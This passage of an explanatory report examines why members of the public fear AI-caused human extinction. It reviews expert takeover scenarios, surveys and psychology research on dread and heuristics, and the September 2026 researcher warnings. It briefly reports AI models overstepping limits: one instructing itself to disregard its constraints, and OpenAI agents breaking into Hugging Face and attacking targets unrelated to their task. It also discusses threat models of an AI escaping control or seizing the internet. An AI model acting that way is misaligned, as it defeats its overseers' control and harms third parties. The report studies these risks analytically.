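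However, a machine can win without being flawless. In the discussion of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, one commenter describes puzzles hundreds of moves deep that people can solve and chess programs can't, and another sums up the lesson as "Dominant doesn't mean perfect". So finding things that an AI does badly isn't enough to show that people would beat it.

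### Can anyone test the claim?

Khlaaf told Scripps News that "scientific claims require falsifiability", because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research institute RAND, makes a similar complaint in the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" that people present as forecasts, because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to everyone's death.

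They are right about the prediction as a whole. If someone gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and humanity survives to 2036, the forecast may still have been reasonable, since it also gave a 90% chance of survival. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast. The same difficulty applies to the claim that AI will never cause extinction, since only extinction could refute it.

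Researchers can test some of the steps, though, such as whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them or evade restrictions. Scripps News mentions that OpenAI had just disclosed more cases of misalignment, including a model that instructed itself to disregard its normal constraints. People disagree about how to interpret such cases. The Los Angeles Times column blames OpenAI for the break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, an AI platform, because the company had deliberately disabled the safeguards that would have prevented it. Either way, these incidents provide evidence about misalignment and resistance to control, but little about whether an AI could kill everyone.

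Xing's objections are about the physical means. He compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one piece out of sequence can ruin the model. He also points out that designs for chemical weapons have long been public, yet the weapons are rare because laws, police and controls on supplies make them hard to produce. When Soares and others reply that a superintelligence would find a way, Xing calls it "handwaving". He accepts this in casual conversation, but wants lawmakers to have a chain of physical and measurable evidence.

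This is strong evidence that knowing a design isn't enough for today's criminals. It's weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because all of Xing's examples of failure involve people. But if the reply to every obstacle is "it would think of something", no obstacle could count against the prediction, and a listener can't tell a serious barrier from a trivial one.

Lee finds a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that people can't control modern AI because its developers grow it through training and don't understand how it works inside. Yet they expect a superintelligence to master living cells, which also grew without a designer, perhaps within a week. Lee suspects that some systems are too complex for anyone to predict without slow experiments. If he is right, an AI would need more time and laboratory work, which would give people more chances to notice what it was doing.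 Soares and Xing seem to disagree mainly about how far intelligence can replace trial and error.

Walsh's version of the objection is less convincing. He argues that intelligence isn't power, and that a paper clip machine would need planning permission and face lawsuits and protesters, but a machine that has escaped human control wouldn't necessarily follow planning rules.

RAND's researchers tried to be more concrete by examining three ways AI might cause extinction: nuclear weapons, diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that such threats "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting extinction would have to overcome major constraints. This approach is closer to what Xing asks for, because it starts with the physical requirements and works backwards. But it can't cover the methods Soares worries about, which are those nobody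 has thought of.

Tim van Erven complained that the AI Impacts survey named no mechanism. He told Scientific American that it also left unclear what the imagined AI could do and when, and he thinks such vagueness distracts people from more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich added that nobody asked the researchers to justify their predictions, and called for funding to assess each risk carefully. If the survey had specified a mechanism, respondents who feared a different one couldn't have said so. Asking them to describe the mechanism they had in mind would have avoided this, though analysing thousands of written answers takes much more work.

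Academic papers have many of the same gaps. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions behind 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of technology companies. A considerable share of the papers linked the loss of control to machines gaining consciousness, self-awareness or similar mental states, an idea that looks like a misunderstanding found only among the public. One paper assumed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

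The review probably makes the field look worse than it is. It draws on a September 2024 search of two academic databases, and it acknowledges that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Much of the most detailed work therefore fell outside its sample, as did anything written since. The review also concludes that these futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible, which is also true of most long-range predictions, including optimistic ones.

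### Which scenario matters most

Specialists who agree that AI could cause an existential catastrophe disagree widely about how. In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that such a catastrophe had happened and to estimate the probability of each possible cause. Seventy-five replied. The survey described five scenarios:

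- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems that have learned to seek influence fail catastrophically.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- AI makes a war between people far worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median estimates for the five scenarios were almost the same, between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%. Most of the alternatives that researchers described in their comments had never appeared in public.

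The medians were similar, but individual researchers didn't necessarily consider the scenarios equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

The organisers advised readers to treat the results with caution, since some scenarios overlapped and the definition of a catastrophe was unclear. That definition also included futures in which people survive. The survey is more than six years old and predates ChatGPT. But newer evidence is scarce, and in 2025 *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* still noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

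Language models agree on the cause far more than the specialists do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers that 241 models gave on 6 November 2026 to the AI Impacts question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Each model also chose the most likely primary cause from four options, shown in random order. Loss of control accounted for 88% of answers at the models' default settings, and 221 of the 241 models chose it in most of their runs. Competitive pressure between companies or countries accounted for 10%, organisational failures for 1% and malicious use for almost none.

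The models' probabilities were also close together. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among AI researchers asked the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what they absorbed in training, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The 241 matching answers therefore shouldn't be counted as independent opinions.

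Forcing a single choice may also have exaggerated the agreement. When Steinberg let Gemini answer freely, it listed four dangers, including misuse. The options also overlap, because the one about competition included companies and armies handing control to AI, which others might call loss of control. Still, people who ask a chatbot for the single most likely cause will almost always get "loss of control", and may assume experts agree. In the 2020 survey, the median researcher gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes over.

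### How much of the vagueness starts with the experts

Someone who read the autumn's articles closely could have learned most of how AI might cause extinction. All four articles that described scenarios explained why an AI might harm people without hating them, using the example of paper clips, an ant hill or a need for more computers. Members of the public leave out this part most often, but experts' silence isn't a good explanation, since the idea has been available for years. More likely, many people never came across it, or they remembered the robots but forgot why an AI might harm people.

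On the physical means, however, the same reader would have found Larsen and Xing flatly disagreeing, a chatbot using the word "neutralizes", and Soares arguing that the method can't be known. Someone who says "it'll be smarter than us, it won't care about us, and I've no idea what it would do" has fairly summarized Soares's position, but probably lacks his argument for why not knowing the method doesn't undermine the prediction.

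Some experts, like the public, have trouble explaining the last step. Walsh's most probable scenario doesn't explain why nobody would survive, and neither do most of Critch and Tsimerman's stories. The argument about resources does explain it, but only if the AI has already won.

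## How fear can form without an explanation

Experts' accounts of AI extinction have gaps, so few members of the public can have learned a complete one, yet many are afraid. Psychologists have described several processes that could produce strong fear in people who know little about the cause, but they developed most of these ideas by studying older hazards, such as nuclear power and terrorism. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, found many studies of how people see AI's risks but little systematic research on how those views form. Much of what follows therefore applies to AI extinction only by analogy.

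### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues wanted to know why some hazards alarm people more than others that kill far more of them. They had 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, rate 30 activities and technologies. This became known as the psychometric method. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans, changing as little as possible. It worked like this:

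1. One group ranked the 30 hazards by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Another group did the same for benefits to society.
2. Everyone judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be.
3. Everyone rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as how new it is, how far a person can control it, and whether people dread it "on the level of a gut reaction".
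4. The researchers averaged the ratings and looked for qualities that rose and fell together.

People tended to dread hazards that they thought would be fatal (a correlation of 0.75) or would kill many people at once (0.68). When several ratings are this closely related, a single underlying score, called a factor, can summarize them. Both studies found two factors, dread and the unknown. The unknown factor covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

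Nuclear power and cars show the difference that dread makes.

| Average rating in the repeat study, 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Dread (7 = great dread) | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Kills many people at once (7 = catastrophic) | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| Personal control (7 = controllable) | 2.19 | 4.41 |
| Unknown to the people exposed (7 = not known) | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| Unknown to science (7 = not known) | 2.47 | 2.15 |

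Participants gave nuclear power a risk score of 64 and cars a score of 50, although cars kill and injure many more people. People's ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83), even though the two samples were small and different from each other.

Across the 30 hazards, dread was only weakly correlated with how well participants thought exposed people understood the danger (−0.19, which could easily be chance). For example, participants dreaded handguns even though they thought the people exposed to them knew the risks well. So dread doesn't seem to depend on ignorance, and learning how a hazard kills may not remove it. People can also greatly dread something they consider fairly unlikely, and *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives nuclear war as an example.

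Later studies support dread better than they support the two-factor model of dread and the unknown. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 hazards, including nine added to reflect current concerns such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared in the averages, but individual people's answers supported them only modestly. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. The main dimension, made up mostly of dread-like qualities, had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people thought each source was. The second dimension explained barely more than the third, and newness was at least as closely tied to dread as to the unknown.

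Extinction from AI would probably fall near nuclear power on such a map, or beyond it. Raters would almost have to call it catastrophic and fatal, since extinction is both by definition, and most would presumably call it new and outside their control. This is an inference from the wording of the scales. People who rate just "artificial intelligence" may be thinking of a chatbot rather than extinction.

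In a more direct test from Germany, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate statements about what AI will do within ten years (*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*). Each person rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, on scales from −100 to +100.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, public | Likelihood, experts | Personal risk, experts |
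|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −76 | 31 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | 44 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | 61 | 65 |
| independently writes scientific articles | 44 | 34 | 19 | 42 |

The public saw more personal risk in surveillance than in the destruction of humanity, and the experts saw more in AI writing scientific articles than in the destruction of humanity. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their figures are rough. Taken literally, these ratings are absurd, because the destruction of humanity would kill everyone. People presumably rated its risk lower because they thought it unlikely, which is sensible even though the survey asked about likelihood separately. Other answers are harder to defend, such as the public's rating of the destruction of humanity as less useless than AI that reduces people's need for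 one another. Brauner and colleagues accept that their survey captured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgments.

The survey didn't measure dread itself. But if dread of extinction dominated how Germans see AI, respondents should have rated the statement about destroying humanity among the riskiest, and they didn't.

### One feeling behind two judgments

People may also judge AI's dangers by how they feel about AI in general, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. When people hear about a technology, they quickly form a good or bad feeling about it, then use that feeling to answer other questions about it. A technology they dislike therefore seems more dangerous and less useful than one they like.

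Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested whether people judge risks by feeling in experiments published in 2000. They gave people information describing either the benefits or the risks of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives as high or low. The passages on benefits contained no information about risk, but people who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimates of the risk. Information about risk likewise affected judgments of benefit. In a separate experiment, people who had to answer quickly showed a stronger tendency to judge risk as low when they judged benefit as high, and the reverse, which is what we would expect if they were relying on feeling in place of thought. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the information experiment with about 1,500 people and published similar results in 2021.

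Fox-Glassman and Weber had separate groups rate risk and benefit, and found no relationship between the two across the 30 hazards. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey asked the same people for both ratings and found a very strong inverse relationship in individual answers. A link between the two judgments through each person's own feeling would explain this pattern. It could also mean that people who have just called something dangerous want their next answer to sound consistent.

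Researchers have found the same pattern for AI. In the German survey, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. Squaring these figures shows that the two judgments share about 41% of their variation among the public, but only 9% among experts. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) also found that AI's perceived social risk and social value are negatively related.

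These results don't show that the feeling came first. A person who has thought hard about AI and concluded that it will ruin their profession would reasonably rate it as risky and not very useful. An experiment like Finucane and colleagues' would be a better test. Researchers could tell one group that AI has greatly improved cancer treatment, tell another nothing, and ask both how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Better cancer treatment has almost nothing to do with whether an AI would resist shutdown, so a lower estimate in the first group would suggest the affect heuristic.

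If the heuristic is at work, strong resentment of AI for taking jobs or filling the internet with fakes could lead someone to fear extinction when a pollster asks about it. They could feel this fear without having thought through how AI would cause extinction.

General dislike of AI may raise people's estimates of extinction risk, but something else must affect them too. In polls, Americans' worry about extinction fell and recovered while their general concern about AI barely changed. If one feeling drove both answers, they should have changed together.

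### A vague threat and little power to cope

Appraisal theory explains emotions by how people evaluate their situation. According to the psychologists Craig Smith and Richard Lazarus, people feel fear or anxiety when something matters to them, conflicts with what they want, poses an ambiguous danger, and leaves them unsure whether they could cope. Someone who knew exactly what was coming and when might feel grief or resolve instead.

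Some of the early evidence came from a 1985 study in which Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked only 16 students to recall times when they had felt each of 15 emotions and describe how they had seen the situation. Uncertainty was one of the things that distinguished fear from the other emotions. These memories can't show whether the uncertainty caused the fear or only accompanied it.

A larger experiment showed that fear can then change beliefs. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues used news stories and writing tasks to make some of 973 Americans feel afraid and others angry about terrorism. Fear raised their estimates of risk and anger lowered them. Both groups had the same attacks in mind, so the emotion itself seems to have made a difference. This suggests that a vague threat from AI could start a loop in which anxiety makes disaster seem more likely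 and the higher estimate increases the anxiety, even if people never learn how the disaster would happen.

Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, used appraisal theory to measure how threatening people find AI. They criticised an earlier American survey, in which about a quarter of people reported heightened fear of robots and AI, because its four questions mixed up robots, AI and job losses. Their scale distinguishes between AI that recognises something, predicts, recommends an action or makes the decision itself. They randomly assigned 891 Germans to think about AI in lending, hiring or medicine. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (not threatening) to 5 (very threatening), then said how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt.

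How threatening people found an AI depended heavily on what it was allowed to do. In medicine, an AI that detects diseases scored 1.84 for perceived threat, while one that decides on the treatment scored 4.02. An AI that decides whom to hire scored highest, at 4.44. People found AI most threatening where it took the decision away from a human, which fits the idea that a lack of control makes a threat feel worse. Kieslich and colleagues offer the loss of human autonomy only as a hypothesis, because they didn't ask participants how well they thought they could cope.

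They also describe the effect of perceived threat on fear as small. A one-point rise in the perceived threat from any one of the four functions went with about 0.19 points more fear. But the effects add up, so someone who found all four functions one point more threatening would be expected to report about 0.74 points more fear, which is substantial on a five-point scale.

The study's limits matter more for extinction than for lending. The researchers measured how threatened people felt but didn't vary it, so they can't show that feeling threatened caused the fear. Their sample was highly educated, and none of the questions concerned anyone's death. Other measures of AI anxiety are even broader. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) surveyed 1,151 adults on nine kinds, including anxiety about being replaced at work and about interacting with AI. A high score for "AI anxiety"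 may therefore have nothing to do with extinction.

Appraisal theory may also help explain why frightened people don't look for an explanation. In a model that communication researcher Kim Witte developed from health campaigns, people who see a serious threat engage with it and gather information if they also see a way to deal with it. Otherwise they become afraid and avoid the subject, much as many people avoid thinking about death. On this view, helplessness both causes the fear and keeps people from looking for an explanation. However, Kieslich and colleagues note that tests have not clearly confirmed the model.

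### Thinking one understands

People may also fail to notice that they lack an explanation. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published 12 studies on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants, many of them Yale students, rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. They then wrote out, step by step, how some of these devices work, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they had to answer a specific question about the device, such as how to pick a lock.

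The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge. People judged fairly accurately how well they knew a procedure, such as baking a cake, or the plot of a film. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake knowing what a device does, or knowing its visible parts, for knowing how it works. They also noted that people rarely have to give causal explanations, so they seldom find out that they can't.

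Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the procedure to politics in 2013, asking Americans about policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After trying to explain how a policy would work, people rated their understanding lower and, on average, took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for their positions did not make people's positions more moderate. The finding became popular because it seemed to offer an easy remedy for extremism.

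Only half of this finding has replicated well. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three replications in 2021, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding the policies less after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become more moderate. Discovering that they can't explain something apparently does little to change how people feel about it.

Researchers have found this illusion of understanding with AI, though not with AI extinction. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave people without technical training explanations of individual decisions by an AI model, and asked how well they understood the model as a whole. The participants became less confident after the researchers tested their understanding.

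Nobody appears to have run the procedure on extinction. It could go as follows.

1. People rate from 1 to 7 how well they understand how AI could lead to the death of every human. They do the same for nuclear war, and say how likely and how worrying they find each danger.
2. Half of them, chosen at random, write out how AI would do it, with each step leading to the next. The others list their reasons for being worried or unworried.
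3. Everyone rates their understanding, the likelihood and their worry again.
4. Judges who don't know the ratings count the causal steps in each account.

The replications suggest that ratings of understanding would fall and worry would hardly change. That would mean the fear had not depended on people believing they understood the danger. Even if worry fell too, the fear would not necessarily be baseless, because someone who can't explain how AI would cause extinction may still be right to fear it. Sceptics should take the same test and explain, step by step, how people would keep control of machines more capable than themselves, and they might do no better.

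Frightened people may also have little illusion of understanding to expose. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who mentioned *Terminator*, readily said that he didn't know where AI would end up. If most frightened people would rate their understanding at 2 out of 7, they already know that they lack an explanation, so the illusion can't be sustaining their fear.

### Stories that supply the ending

Films give people a picture of AI destroying humanity, whether or not they remember the plot. People tend to think an event is more common or more likely when they can easily picture it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, published in 1973, people heard lists of men's and women's names. Each list had slightly more names of one sex, but the other sex's names were more famous. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the more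 famous names had more names on the list.

In an experiment closer to the case of AI, Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining the symptoms made the disease seem more likely when they were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles. When they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, the effort of imagining them made the disease seem less likely. Robots in a ruined city are easy to picture, while an AI quietly acquiring computers and laboratory access is hard to picture. If the comparison holds, the image of the catastrophe could frighten people more than the steps that lead to it. But neither experiment involved AI, and people may not judge the risk of extinction the way they judge the risk of catching a disease.

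Surveys show that the public knows the stories and finds most of them unsettling. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about eight common visions of AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two of the eight, in which AI makes life easier or longer, caused more excitement than concern. About a quarter of respondents equated AI with robots. This association may have weakened since ChatGPT came out, though focus groups in 2026 still brought up robot films after some prompting.

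Showing that films cause the fear is harder. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue in *Are the robots taking over?* that films such as *I, Robot* have fed a "mass hysteria" about doomsday, and that lack of education about AI is among the main causes of concern about existential risk. The paper reports no experiment, and two of its three authors work for Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI risk. As evidence of hysteria, it cites the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But many of the signatories were AI researchers, who presumably knew how language models differ from the robots in films. The paper also treats AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction as a sign that the threat is low, which ignores how bad extinction would be.

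Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) surveyed Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. People who had watched more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to such weapons, and reminding keen science fiction viewers of popular culture strengthened the link. The first result may only mean that people who already worry about killer robots enjoy films about them. The second is better evidence that popular culture influences opinion, because the researchers controlled who got the reminder. But the survey measured opposition to these weapons, not belief that humanity will die out.

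In the German survey, the public on average rated loss of control (+18) as more likely than the destruction of humanity (−20). People made this distinction even without a causal account, and experts also struggle to explain how the first would lead to the second. If people jumped straight from "AI is out of control" to "everyone dies", they would rate the two as about equally likely. The difference is a reason to doubt that the image of the ending simply replaces the steps, and films may influence what people picture more than what they believe.

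### Is the unease reasonable anyway?

Fear that forms without an explanation can still be justified. People avoid mushrooms they don't recognise without knowing which toxin would harm them. Another reading of the evidence is that vague unease about AI is likewise a sensible response to a powerful new technology that ordinary people can't influence, rather than a bias.

This reading predicts that people will be more uneasy about some uses of AI than others, and in the threat study, Germans were relaxed about AI that detects disease but alarmed by AI that decides on treatment. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans distinguish AI from climate science and from science in general, and that their strongest concern is unintended consequences. "Unintended consequences" is a fair everyday description of misalignment. People who name this concern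 have identified a feature of AI that also worries experts, though they have not explained how it could lead to extinction.

If the unease were only a reaction to novelty, it should fade as people get used to AI. The same American study found that perceptions of AI did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more people adopted it, and concluded that the negativity was more than a passing moral panic. But one year is a short time, and persistence alone proves little, since fear of flying has also persisted through a century of air travel.

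People's sense of powerlessness is also largely accurate, since hardly any of them could change a company's plans. Respondents to *Scary Robots* felt they had no control over how AI develops, citing the power of companies and governments or saying that technology can't be stopped. But powerlessness is a better reason to feel bad than to expect disaster. Being unable to change an asteroid's path doesn't make it more likely to hit Earth. With AI, powerlessness has some bearing on the danger, because the people who make the decisions may gain from risks that everyone else has to share.

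The rival reading is weaker for fear of extinction in particular. Electricity and the microwave oven were also new, and most people had no say in how they developed. Novelty and lack of control justify caution, but to conclude that everyone will die, a person also needs a causal account or a source they have reason to believe.

An experiment could help distinguish reasonable unease from anxiety. Researchers could tell one group about a safety measure that experts consider effective but that the public has no part in. They could invite another group to join a public consultation, after telling them it won't affect how companies build AI. They could then measure fear and powerlessness, using questions such as "because of AI, do you feel powerless?" from *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs. If people are responding to the danger, the safety measure should reassure them more than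 the consultation. If the consultation reassured them just as much, their fear would depend on how helpless they felt, regardless of the danger.

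## Believing or doubting the people who give the warning

Someone who can't explain how AI would kill everyone may still have a good reason to expect it, if people who understand AI have told them so. Philosophers call this "belief by testimony", and people hold most of their scientific beliefs this way. Nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes lung cancer, but few could describe what the smoke does to a cell. Scientists depend on testimony too. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for every part of it.

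"The experts say so" can therefore be a sound reason for fear, depending on the experts. In 2001 another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, listed the evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track record. Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction, and a layperson will struggle to judge the technical arguments. That leaves agreement, credentials and interests, all of which people argued about when AI researchers issued a series of warnings in September 2026.

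### Relying on what experts know

In 2016, the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether people confuse experts' knowledge with their own. They made up natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without a source of light. Some participants read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, and others that scientists could not yet explain it. Neither group read an explanation, but participants rated their own understanding higher when they thought scientists understood the phenomenon. Sloman and Rabb called this a community of knowledge.

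The effect disappeared when participants read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People seem to treat others' knowledge as partly their own only if they can access it.

If the effect carries over to AI, people who hear that leading scientists understand how AI could end humanity may feel they roughly understand it too, and never notice the missing steps. But a warning that AI's own developers don't know how to control it should make people feel they understand less. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

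Deference to scientists evidently doesn't go with greater alarm about AI, which suggests that it isn't the main source of the fear. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and divided them by how much authority they grant science. Among those who grant it little, 52.9% gave AI one of the top two ratings for risk to society, compared with 44.4% of the middle group and 48.4% of those who grant science the most authority.

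Deference to scientists does go with seeing more benefit in AI. In the most deferential group, 36.6% gave AI one of the top two ratings for benefit to society, compared with 18.0% in the least deferential group. Part of this link comes from the measure of deference itself, which includes confidence that science and technology are good for society. The survey also measured views of risk in general, not of extinction. Scientists disagree about AI, so a person who wants to defer to them has no single view to adopt.

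### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In posts on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces nearly in full, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior people choose their words carefully in the press but express fear in private.

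Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied within minutes that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI more capable than people, also backed the warning. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he added that employees in more senior roles are generally more concerned.

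These warnings were about future AI, not the chatbots people already use. Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI. Coxon told CNN that current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to the point of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

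*What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) shows Coxon's first post on X with 167 million views and 162,000 reposts. One person can view a post several times, so the number of readers was certainly lower, but many others heard about the warning in the news.

Coxon's resignation posts were mostly testimony. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources, which covers capability and the means to act. He hinted at misalignment by asking whether researchers wanted to train a superintelligence without rigorously understanding its mind. But he didn't explain why it would kill people or why nobody would survive. Geudens, a newsletter writer who is hostile to Coxon's politics, complained that the posts go from "very powerful" to "kills everybody" without explanation. That's a fair description, though few people would set out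 a full argument in a resignation announcement.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

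Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

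The heads of the AI companies had endorsed slower development, but a casual reader could easily conclude that they had endorsed Coxon's forecast. Neither of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was about everyone dying. A hijacked internet would be a disaster, but people would survive it.

### Did the polls move?

To show that the warnings changed opinion, a pollster would have had to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September. No pollster appears to have published such a comparison for extinction.

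The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) claims that the week "did move the numbers", and cites the Politico poll of 13–15 September. But a single poll can't show a change, and the earlier Yahoo/YouGov poll it also cites used a different question.

Two pollsters did repeat their questions about AI in general. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times. Birnbaum (2026) reported the Quinnipiac University Poll's first result in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, and Quinnipiac published its second on 30 September.

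| Repeated question | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August) | 39% (poll ending 20 September) |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose three points between August and September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, the margin of error on the change is about 3.8 points, so the rise could be chance. The Quinnipiac figure fell slightly, and Quinnipiac described it as little changed.

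These questions may also have missed a real effect. In the past, Americans' worry about extinction has moved separately from their general concern about AI, so it could have jumped in September 2026 without affecting either result in the table.

The rise in fear of extinction that YouGov found among liberals doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings either, because it covers the period from 2023 to September 2026. YouGov also reported that month, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), that worries about AI were growing. A rise between two polls can be attributed to the warnings only if the earlier poll took place just before them.

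Researchers may still be able to find out. If a survey about AI was under way on 8 September, they could compare the people who answered before Coxon's post with those who answered after it.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, meaning that AI will kill everyone unless people change course. How much should a warning from an AI researcher change this? It depends on how much likelier the researcher would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, puts it like this:

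odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real / chance of the warning if it isn't).

A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If a warning is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing it raises the odds to 5 to 99, which is a probability of 5 / (5 + 99), or about 5%. A second and third warning can each multiply the odds again, but only if the warnings are independent, meaning that once we know whether the danger is real, one person's warning doesn't make another's any more likely.

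| What the listener hears | Odds | Probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One warning, five times likelier if the danger is real | 5 to 99 | About 5% |
| Three people repeating one source | 5 to 99 | About 5% |
| Three people whose evidence partly overlaps (factors of 5, 2 and 2) | 20 to 99 | About 17% |
| Three independent warnings, each five times likelier if the danger is real | 125 to 99 | About 56% |

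The three warnings together make extinction more likely than not if they are independent, but it remains unlikely if they aren't. Goldman made the same point without numbers, using the example of a guru whose followers would repeat anything he told them. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own claim.

The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were only partly independent. Hubinger and Marks are specialists with their own reasons for concern, so they weren't merely repeating Coxon. But all three had worked at the same company, where they could hear the same arguments, and Hubinger and Marks spoke up in response to Coxon. The factors of 2 in the table are invented, but using them is more realistic than treating the warnings as fully independent.

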